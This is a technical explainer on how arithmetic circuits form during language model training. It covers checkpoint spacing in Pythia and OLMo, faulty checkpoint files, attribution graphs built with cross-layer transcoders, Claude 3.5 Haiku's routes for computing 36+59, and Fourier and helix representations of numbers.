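# How Circuits Form During Neural Network Training: Attribution Graphs, Phase Changes and the Case of Addition

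## What it means to watch a circuit form, and which models allow it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its computation depends on its weights, which number from millions to many billions. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of small steps to improve the network's predictions of a large body of text. The network learns its procedure for adding two numbers during training. No programmer writes that procedure, so anyone who wants to know it has to reconstruct it from the network's internal activity. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this, usually by identifying circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that together carry out one task.

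Most circuit research studies models that have finished training. A smaller body of work examines copies that developers saved during training to find out when each part of a circuit appeared, how quickly, and why. Addition suits this work well because anyone can generate thousands of sums and check the answers, and researchers already know a good deal about how trained models represent numbers.

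### How a transformer gets from "36+59=" to 95

Almost all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, represents each whole number up to 999 as a single token (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026, *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*). It therefore receives "36+59=" as four tokens (36, +, 59, =), and the right answer, 95, is one more token. The token 36 does not itself indicate three tens and six units, so the model has to learn this during training.

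Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ changes the stream $h$ like this:

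$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vectors and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. We can therefore ask how much each part contributed to an answer.

Attention heads move information between positions. At first, the stream at "=" contains nothing about 36 or 59. A head computes a query at "=" and a key at every position up to and including "=". It converts the matches between the query and the keys into weights that sum to one, uses these weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "=". If the keys at 36 and 59 match the query well, information about both numbers reaches "=".

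The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative sums to zero) and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back to the stream. For example, one neuron might be active when the units digits are 6 and 9 and push the output towards numbers ending in 5. If another were active for totals in the nineties, the two together would single out 95.

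After the last layer, the network converts the stream at "=" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. Researchers often track the difference between the logits of the right answer and a particular wrong answer, because it can change long before the top-ranked token does.

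### Features, circuits and two experiments

The imagined neurons above are tidier than most real ones. Researchers use the word feature for a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as "ends in 6". Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the property.

Single neurons often make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than its vectors have dimensions, so it places them along nearly perpendicular directions and each neuron helps represent several features. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Barez and colleagues treat superposition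 as a hypothesis, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out a particular task. Some studies look for the attention heads and MLPs that reproduce a behaviour over a whole set of prompts. Others trace the features active on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

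A circuit diagram is a claim about causes, which researchers can test with ablation and patching. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what depends on it. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, and replacing it with its average over many other prompts disturbs the rest of the network less. Patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. For example, a researcher could run the model on "36+19=", store what one attention head adds at "=", and then run "36+59=" with the stored activity in place of the head's own. If the logit of 95 falls and that of 55 rises, the head was carrying information about the second number.

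### What the finished model hides

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. The last checkpoint contains the parts the model ended up with, but no record of the order in which they appeared or of earlier mechanisms that have since faded.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) documents such a case in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying training. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with Mary, the name that occurs once. By the end of training, Pythia 160M (160 million parameters) scores the correct name above the repeated one on nearly every such prompt. At step 2,000 of 143,000, it did so on only 31.7% of them, well below the 50% expected by chance. Its error in predicting ordinary text fell steadily during the same period, so the usual training curve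 did not reveal the problem.

The cause was that the model learned to copy the repeated name, John, before it learned to suppress it. At step 2,000, a set of attention heads was already copying the name into the prediction, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference (Mary minus John) by 0.804. In the finished model, another head suppresses the repeated name. That head placed under 1% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin moved the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. They could not establish why training produced the copying first.

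Their work also shows that patching can identify a position that matters without revealing what information is there. They replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. A random vector of the same length had almost exactly the same effect at both checkpoints. A similar reversal appeared in number prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 23. Disturbing the representation of the starting year helped slightly at step 1,000 but did serious damage later.

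The heads that make up a circuit can also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, through ten checkpoints in each of three models of roughly a billion active parameters. About two thirds of the heads in the final circuit already qualified as induction heads within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. Xu also searched the early checkpoints afresh. Of all the heads found in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third appeared in both, because some strong early heads lost the role and others took it up late. Tracing the final circuit's heads backwards shows when they took up the role but misses the heads that lost it, so each checkpoint needs its own search.

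### Choosing a training run

Watching a circuit form requires checkpoints from training, which most developers do not publish. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges this and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as the practical options. Most developers also do not publish runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Without several such runs, researchers cannot tell whether a pattern is a regular result of training or an accident of one run.

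| | Pythia | OLMo family | One's own small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint after the random start | 2 million tokens | 2 billion (OLMo 1B), 20 billion (OLMoE) | free choice |
| Later spacing | 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens | 1,000 steps at the closest in recent studies, or 4.2 billion tokens for OLMo 2 7B | free choice; 50 steps in one 160M run |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | 3 trillion (OLMo 1B), 5 trillion (OLMoE) | usually under 20 billion |
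| Seeds | ten for sizes up to 410M, one above | one long first-stage run per size | as many as the budget allows |
| Training data | public, in a known order | public | designed for the question |

Pythia has the best coverage of early training. According to the Pythia Paths notes, each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step to 143,000. EleutherAI's model card for *pythia 70m* says that all eight original sizes saw the same data in the same order, so the data can't explain differences between sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) adds nine more seeds for each of five small sizes, bringing the total for those sizes to fifty runs. Most of the new seeds change both the starting weights and the data order, but EleutherAI also lists 160M runs in which only the data order differs.

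The drawback of the Pythia models is their age. They are small and were trained briefly by the standards of 2026, so abilities that emerge late in training may never appear in them. OLMo runs are ten or more times longer and produce more capable models, but they lack checkpoints from the earliest part of training. Xu dates the induction circuit in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, to 20 billion tokens, but that is the first checkpoint, so the circuit may have formed at any time before it.

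For addition, the model's vocabulary also matters. Hong and colleagues report that in Pythia every number up to 198 is a single token, which covers every sum of two two-digit numbers (99 + 99 = 198). OLMo 2 is the safer choice for sums of three-digit numbers because it has a single token for every number up to 999, though answers of 1,000 or more still take more than one token.

Training one's own model removes most of these constraints. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) trained a 257-million-parameter model because the released checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model, were too far apart for its purposes. Hong and colleagues trained 53-million-parameter models on data in which 2% of the tokens belonged to addition problems, with eight seeds per condition. But those runs lasted 300 million tokens, the amount Pythia was trained on in its first 143 steps. Such runs alone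 cannot show whether a circuit forms the same way in larger models trained on data with less addition.

### How the spacing limits the dates

Suppose a feature is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next. It appeared somewhere in between, and the uncertainty is the number of steps between them times the tokens per step. One Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so after step 1,000 the uncertainty is

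$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 \approx 2.1 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

If an attention head that fetches the first number formed at step 4,200 and a feature for the units digit formed at step 4,800, both would first appear in the checkpoint at step 5,000, and we couldn't tell which came first. The early checkpoints are much closer together, with about 0.54 billion tokens between steps 256 and 512.

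Low points are harder to date than first appearances, because the true minimum can lie on either side of the worst checkpoint. Pythia 160M did worst on the Mary-and-John task at step 2,000, so its real low point may be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, a range of 4.2 billion tokens. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, a retrained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps through this period. Its low point is at step 2,850, give or take 50 steps, a range of about 0.2 billion tokens. Because the two low points come from different training runs, the 850-step difference between them does not measure the error caused by the first model's wider checkpoint spacing.

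Few studies use every available checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled roughly every 20 billion tokens to treat several model families alike. In Pythia that is about 9,500 training steps, so the whole dip on the names task would probably fall between the first two samples and be missed. Hong and colleagues' series for OLMo 2 7B jumps from 210 billion tokens to 630 billion, a gap longer than Pythia's entire training. Such series can show the order of events that lie far apart, but they cannot establish that a change was sudden, because a phase change (a short stretch of much faster change) and a slow climb look the same when both fit between two checkpoints.

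Resuming training from a released checkpoint may fill the gaps only approximately. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) resumed training from step 0 with the original software but fewer GPUs. The resulting weights were very close to the published ones but never identical, and in a 70M control run the difference grew with every stretch of training.

### Identical files under different labels

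Before studying how a circuit forms, researchers have to check that each checkpoint comes from the training step on its label. In November 2026 Hong and colleagues left Pythia-2.8B out of their experiments because of a fault in the files on the Hugging Face Hub, the site that hosts most open models. They found that the weight files for steps 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 had the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The files for steps 64,000 and 143,000 also matched each other, and all five checkpoints gave identical results.

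An addition study on those files would have found a mature circuit at step 1,000 and no change afterwards, which would have looked like a striking discovery about early learning.

Li had described the fault that February, and in more detail. EleutherAI has published five generations of the 2.8B repositories, and the last three contain damaged files for the version trained on the standard data. In the newest, the error depends on which file format the software loads. One format holds the same weights at every step, while the other holds a plausible history from a different model, the one trained on deduplicated data (the same corpus with repeated documents removed). The second error is worse because the curves would look normal. Li found no such problem in the first two generations, or in the deduplicated files of the last two, though he suspects that the "deduplicated" model was in fact trained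 on the standard data.

Pythia-2.8B is the worst case, but not the only one. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already excluded that size over a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the order of its data. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) had to mask a defective checkpoint of Pythia-1B at step 116,000. According to Pythia Paths, the repositories for the 14M and 31M models held versions trained on deduplicated data until late February 2026, while their nine other seeds had been trained on the standard data. Published comparisons across those seeds therefore mix the effects of the seed with those of deduplication.

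Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, formally required every checkpoint file to have a distinct hash before it could enter the analysis, and this rule caught the 2.8B files in time. Hashes are not enough, however, because software can save the same weights again with a different header, which changes the hash, and a file copied from another model will also pass as distinct. Measuring each checkpoint's loss on one fixed text reveals a model that never changes, and comparing its weights with those of its sister models reveals checkpoints copied from them. It is also useful to record the exact revision of every file. Li reported that EleutherAI was repairing the repositories, so the same label may later lead to different weights.

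## How an attribution graph describes a finished circuit

To trace how a circuit formed, we first need a description of the finished circuit. Two papers published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025 provide one for addition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from five organisations, later reported that several teams had rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and reproduced many of the original findings.

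### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Single neurons often make poor features, so the method replaces the MLPs with a more readable substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input, using far more units than the MLP has neurons but activating only a few of them on any one token. These units are the features in the graph. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) traced circuits through ordinary transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues extended that circuit-tracing algorithm to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

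Let $x^\ell$ be the stream that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the MLP's true output. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ determine what it adds to the reconstruction at each layer. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction at layer 3 is therefore a sum of contributions from the active features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

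Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\right)$$

The tanh function levels off, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

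The extra decoders make explanations shorter. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders represent each round of amplification with a new feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. Collapsing a path can also remove steps that the model really takes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates in a toy model whose true circuit is known.

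### Making the substitute exact for one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model, which on its own only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same top-ranked token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which were chosen so that the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The mismatch arises partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

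For a single prompt, researchers can close the gap. They run the original model and record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token position. They then add each difference back as a fixed vector, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors that normalise the size of the stream before each layer at their values from that run. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way, because even with a useless transcoder the error nodes would supply whatever was missing.

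Freezing makes direct effects linear. Normally, a change in the stream at "=" can alter how much attention a head pays to 59, and the effect of the change then depends on everything else in the stream. With the attention weights fixed, a head only moves information by a fixed linear rule, and doubling a feature's activity doubles its direct effect on any later feature's input. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

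$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that determines what the target responds to. The matrix $J$ sums every linear route from source to target that does not pass through another MLP, whether through attention heads or straight along the residual stream. The sum of all the edges into a feature is its input before the threshold.

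A graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path through the graph starts at one of them.

### A small graph with invented numbers

The following graph has four nodes: the token 59, a feature at "=" for "the second number ends in 9", an error node, and the logit of 95. All the numbers are invented. Tokens and error nodes count as having an activation of 1.

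| Edge | Activation × weight | Contribution | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| token → feature | 1 × 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| error → feature | 1 × 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| feature → logit | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| token → logit | 1 × 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| error → logit | 1 × (−1.0) | −1.0 | 0.20 |

The feature receives 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 4. The logit receives 3.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 3.0.

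The last column shows the absolute value of each contribution as a share of the total for the same target, also counted in absolute values. A node's total influence on the logit is the product of the shares along each path, added up over all paths. The token's direct path contributes 0.20 and its path through the feature contributes 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so its total influence is 0.65. The error node's total influence is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.35.

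Real graphs have far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra gives the same result. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of shares, with targets as rows and sources as columns, the total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The first term counts direct edges, the second counts paths of two steps, and so on.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes, here 0.65. The completeness score, a related but more lenient measure, averages the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the example it is (0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75) / 1.60 ≈ 0.78.

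The shares ignore signs, so neither score measures a net effect. In the example, the error node subtracts 1.0 from the logit directly and adds 0.75 through the feature. Its net contribution is only −0.25 out of 3.0, but its influence is 0.35.

Ameisen and colleagues published scores for one example prompt. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Recent scores are not much higher. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder, trained on the open model Qwen3-8B, that can activate more features in the layers that are hardest to reproduce. It averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts, the best of the four designs compared in the paper. More than a third of the influence in those graphs still began at error nodes.

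### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that account for about 80% of it, then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500. The thresholds, which they call arbitrary, affect both the size and the completeness of the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, and a more generous one left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87.

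Next, the researchers sort related features into groups called supernodes. In a graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three mattered because the word starts with D, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. Researchers do this by hand because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. The simple diagrams in both papers therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

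To test a diagram, researchers change features in the original model. Setting a group of features to zero often has too little effect, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so researchers usually set the group to the negative of its normal activity. They apply the change to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, run the remaining layers normally but with attention frozen, and check how later features and the answer change.

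Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always lower B's activation, because the edge was calculated from the same weights that the experiment uses. The effects on the features that B feeds and on the final answer are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

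Across 20 prompts, the graph's influence values had a rank correlation of 0.72 with measurements of how much removing one feature changed another (1 would mean identical rankings). Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement worsened over the following layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

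### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95

The addition prompt was "calc: 36+59=". It included the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model does much better with it. Haiku gets all such two-digit sums right.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, but this works badly for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what tended to follow it in the texts, but it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they ran all of them through the model and plotted each feature's activity at "=" on a 100 × 100 grid, with one number along each axis. In these operand plots, a feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as ten parallel stripes, and one for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band. The feature for 6 and 9 appears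 as a regular grid of dots.

With features labelled this way, the graph for 36+59 shows two main routes to the answer:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a middle route of moderate precision. The routes meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of 95. The size estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate within 5 of the true sum picks out the right one. Here the estimate of 92 is only 3 away.

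The middle row contains what the papers call lookup table features, which hold entries from the one-digit addition table. There is a mathematical reason for this extra stage. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one term from each number. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two last digits, and was active for 6+9 and for 7+8. Write $g$ for the contribution of the first digit and $h$ for that of the second. Then

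$$[g(6)+h(9)] + [g(7)+h(8)] = [g(6)+h(8)] + [g(7)+h(9)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 6+8 or 7+9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. The model avoids this by detecting 6+9 and 7+8 separately and combining the results in a later layer.

Interventions support the separation into routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the rough-size features of the two numbers instead, the size route weakened and the answer kept its last digit. That each route can fail without the other is better evidence for the separation than either wrong answer, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 would fit a model that used the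 remaining digit twice, since 9+9 ends in 8, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, and it gave 91.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described a different method, in which it added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also drew a graph for the conversational version of the question, and found the same kinds of features as before rather than the schoolbook procedure. In their explanation, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to perform addition separately, through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Researchers studying circuit formation therefore can't use a model's explanation in place of measuring its internal activity.

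Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 lookup feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, as well as in sums written with a plus sign. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year of publication. The publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the lookup feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

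An attribution graph covers one prompt, so the graph for 36+59 doesn't by itself show how the model adds in general. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also examined the weights that connect addition features directly along the residual stream, which are the same for every prompt. As in the graph, lookup features fed the matching sum features. For example, the lookup features for 6+9 and 7+8 both fed the sum features for "ends in 5". This worked because they looked only at features active on addition problems. Across all features, many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Even for addition, the description depends on the method, and researchers who start from how models represent numbers describe the same task in terms of periodic components.

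### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Error nodes are a common obstacle. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature that another part of the model has switched off can be crucial to the answer.

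The other large gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention. Since the method takes attention weights as given, a graph can show that information about 59 reached "=" but not why an attention head moved it there. In some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model selected that word, which is the interesting part of what an induction head does.

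In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score measures how well a query matches a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If the stream at the query position is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of vectors $u_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score splits into pairs:

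$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Each term is the amount by which a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, raises or lowers the head's score. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it, so researchers know which heads to examine.

With this extension, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by connecting only features in adjacent layers. They found those features with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into sparse features instead of imitating the MLPs. As a result, the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may describe little beyond the prompt being analyzed.

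For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the extended graph showed why certain attention heads copied the name "Sally". Features for "name of an aunt or uncle" were active at both the second "Aunt" and "Sally", and this match raised the heads' attention scores. When the researchers removed these features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected set of heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

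They also examined another arithmetic task, in which Haiku has to say whether "18+5=23" is correct. They found no clear sign that the model first worked out 23 and then compared it with the stated answer. Instead, a feature at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5 matched the "5" in the question. This raised the scores of heads that respond to consistent statements and lowered those of heads that respond to inconsistent ones. With "18+6=23" the effects reversed. Checking a sum and producing one may therefore rely on different circuits, so researchers studying how addition forms have to decide which of the two they are testing. The interventions they describe on these heads used a question about the colour of a banana, so the causal evidence for the arithmetic case is indirect.

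Even the extended method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores of every other position. A single edge can also involve dozens of heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this number by training the model further to make its attention sparse. In ten graphs, a version of GPT-2 trained this way needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original model's circuits may differ.

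## How trained language models add, and which signs of it can be measured

The attribution graph for 36+59 shows separate routes for the size and the last digit of the sum, with lookup features on those routes. Researchers using other methods describe this kind of addition as a rotation of circles, or as the combined effect of hundreds of simple rules. Researchers who start from different descriptions would look for different signs in an early checkpoint, so they could disagree about when the same circuit formed.

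### Where in the network the sum appears

Researchers broadly agree on the path that information takes. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, to find how little communication between tokens it needs. In the early layers, they replaced the vector at each token with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position, which erased everything the vector had picked up about the other numbers. The model could still add three numbers when they did this in about the first half of its layers. The last token then needed to read from the other tokens in only two layers, and could finish the sum without them. This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solved, but only 85.4% of the two-number sums, so the full model probably uses some of the communication they removed.

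*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) located the handover more precisely for three-digit sums in the same model. Copying the last token's residual stream from one sum into another never transferred the answer at layer 16 or earlier, and always did from layer 17 onwards. Switching off attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, but switching it off at layer 17 as well brought accuracy close to zero.

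Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Unlike these interventions, they don't show whether the model uses the information they read. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on every layer of the chat version of Llama-3-8B. The probes could read carries from about layer 14, and accuracy for both the carries and the sum was near 100% by layer 19. Probes for the separate digits of the answer reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. Yan interprets the sequence as four stages, in which the model recognises the form of the problem, computes, represents the digits of the result and prepares the output.

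Yan also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's stream into logits as if that layer were the last. The right answer first reached the top rank between layers 23 and 31. But in the base model, the last token already controls the answer at layer 17. A study that used only the logit lens would therefore place the answer several layers too late, and at an early checkpoint it might miss an answer that the output layer can't yet decode.

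A probe can also fail because the information it was trained to detect is present in a different orientation. In the 2026 experiments, Yan used sums with a particular hundreds digit to learn directions in the stream for properties such as "the tens digit is 5". Adding such a direction changed the tens digit as intended in those sums, but usually failed when the hundreds digit was different. Applying a fitted rotation to the directions restored most of the effect.

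### Periodic components and the helix

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what happens in these layers in pretrained language models, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.74% of unseen sums. They then used a Fourier transform to split each attention module's and MLP's contribution to the logits of all the number tokens into waves of different periods. A wave of period 2, for example, raises the logits of all even numbers or all odd ones.

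Besides slow waves, Zhou and colleagues found strong components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The slow waves favoured numbers near the right answer, and the fast ones selected among those numbers by remainder. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs cut accuracy to 35.9%, with errors typically of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs cut it to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. They therefore attributed the answer's approximate size mainly to the MLPs and its remainders mainly to attention. Later work on models without fine-tuning attributes more of both to the MLPs than to attention.

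The number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at the network's input, had the same periods. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random initialization, it reached 54% accuracy, but with frozen embeddings from the pretrained model it reached 100% in all five runs. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer also has an influence, determining whether periodic structure emerges in models trained only on addition.

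Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave these components a geometric form. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through three models without fine-tuning: GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%). They modelled the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

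$B(a)$ has nine entries: the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles. They fitted the matrix $C$ by regression, and it gives each entry a direction in the stream. One circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran sums with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix's value for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result is not merely due to nine terms being flexible enough to fit anything.

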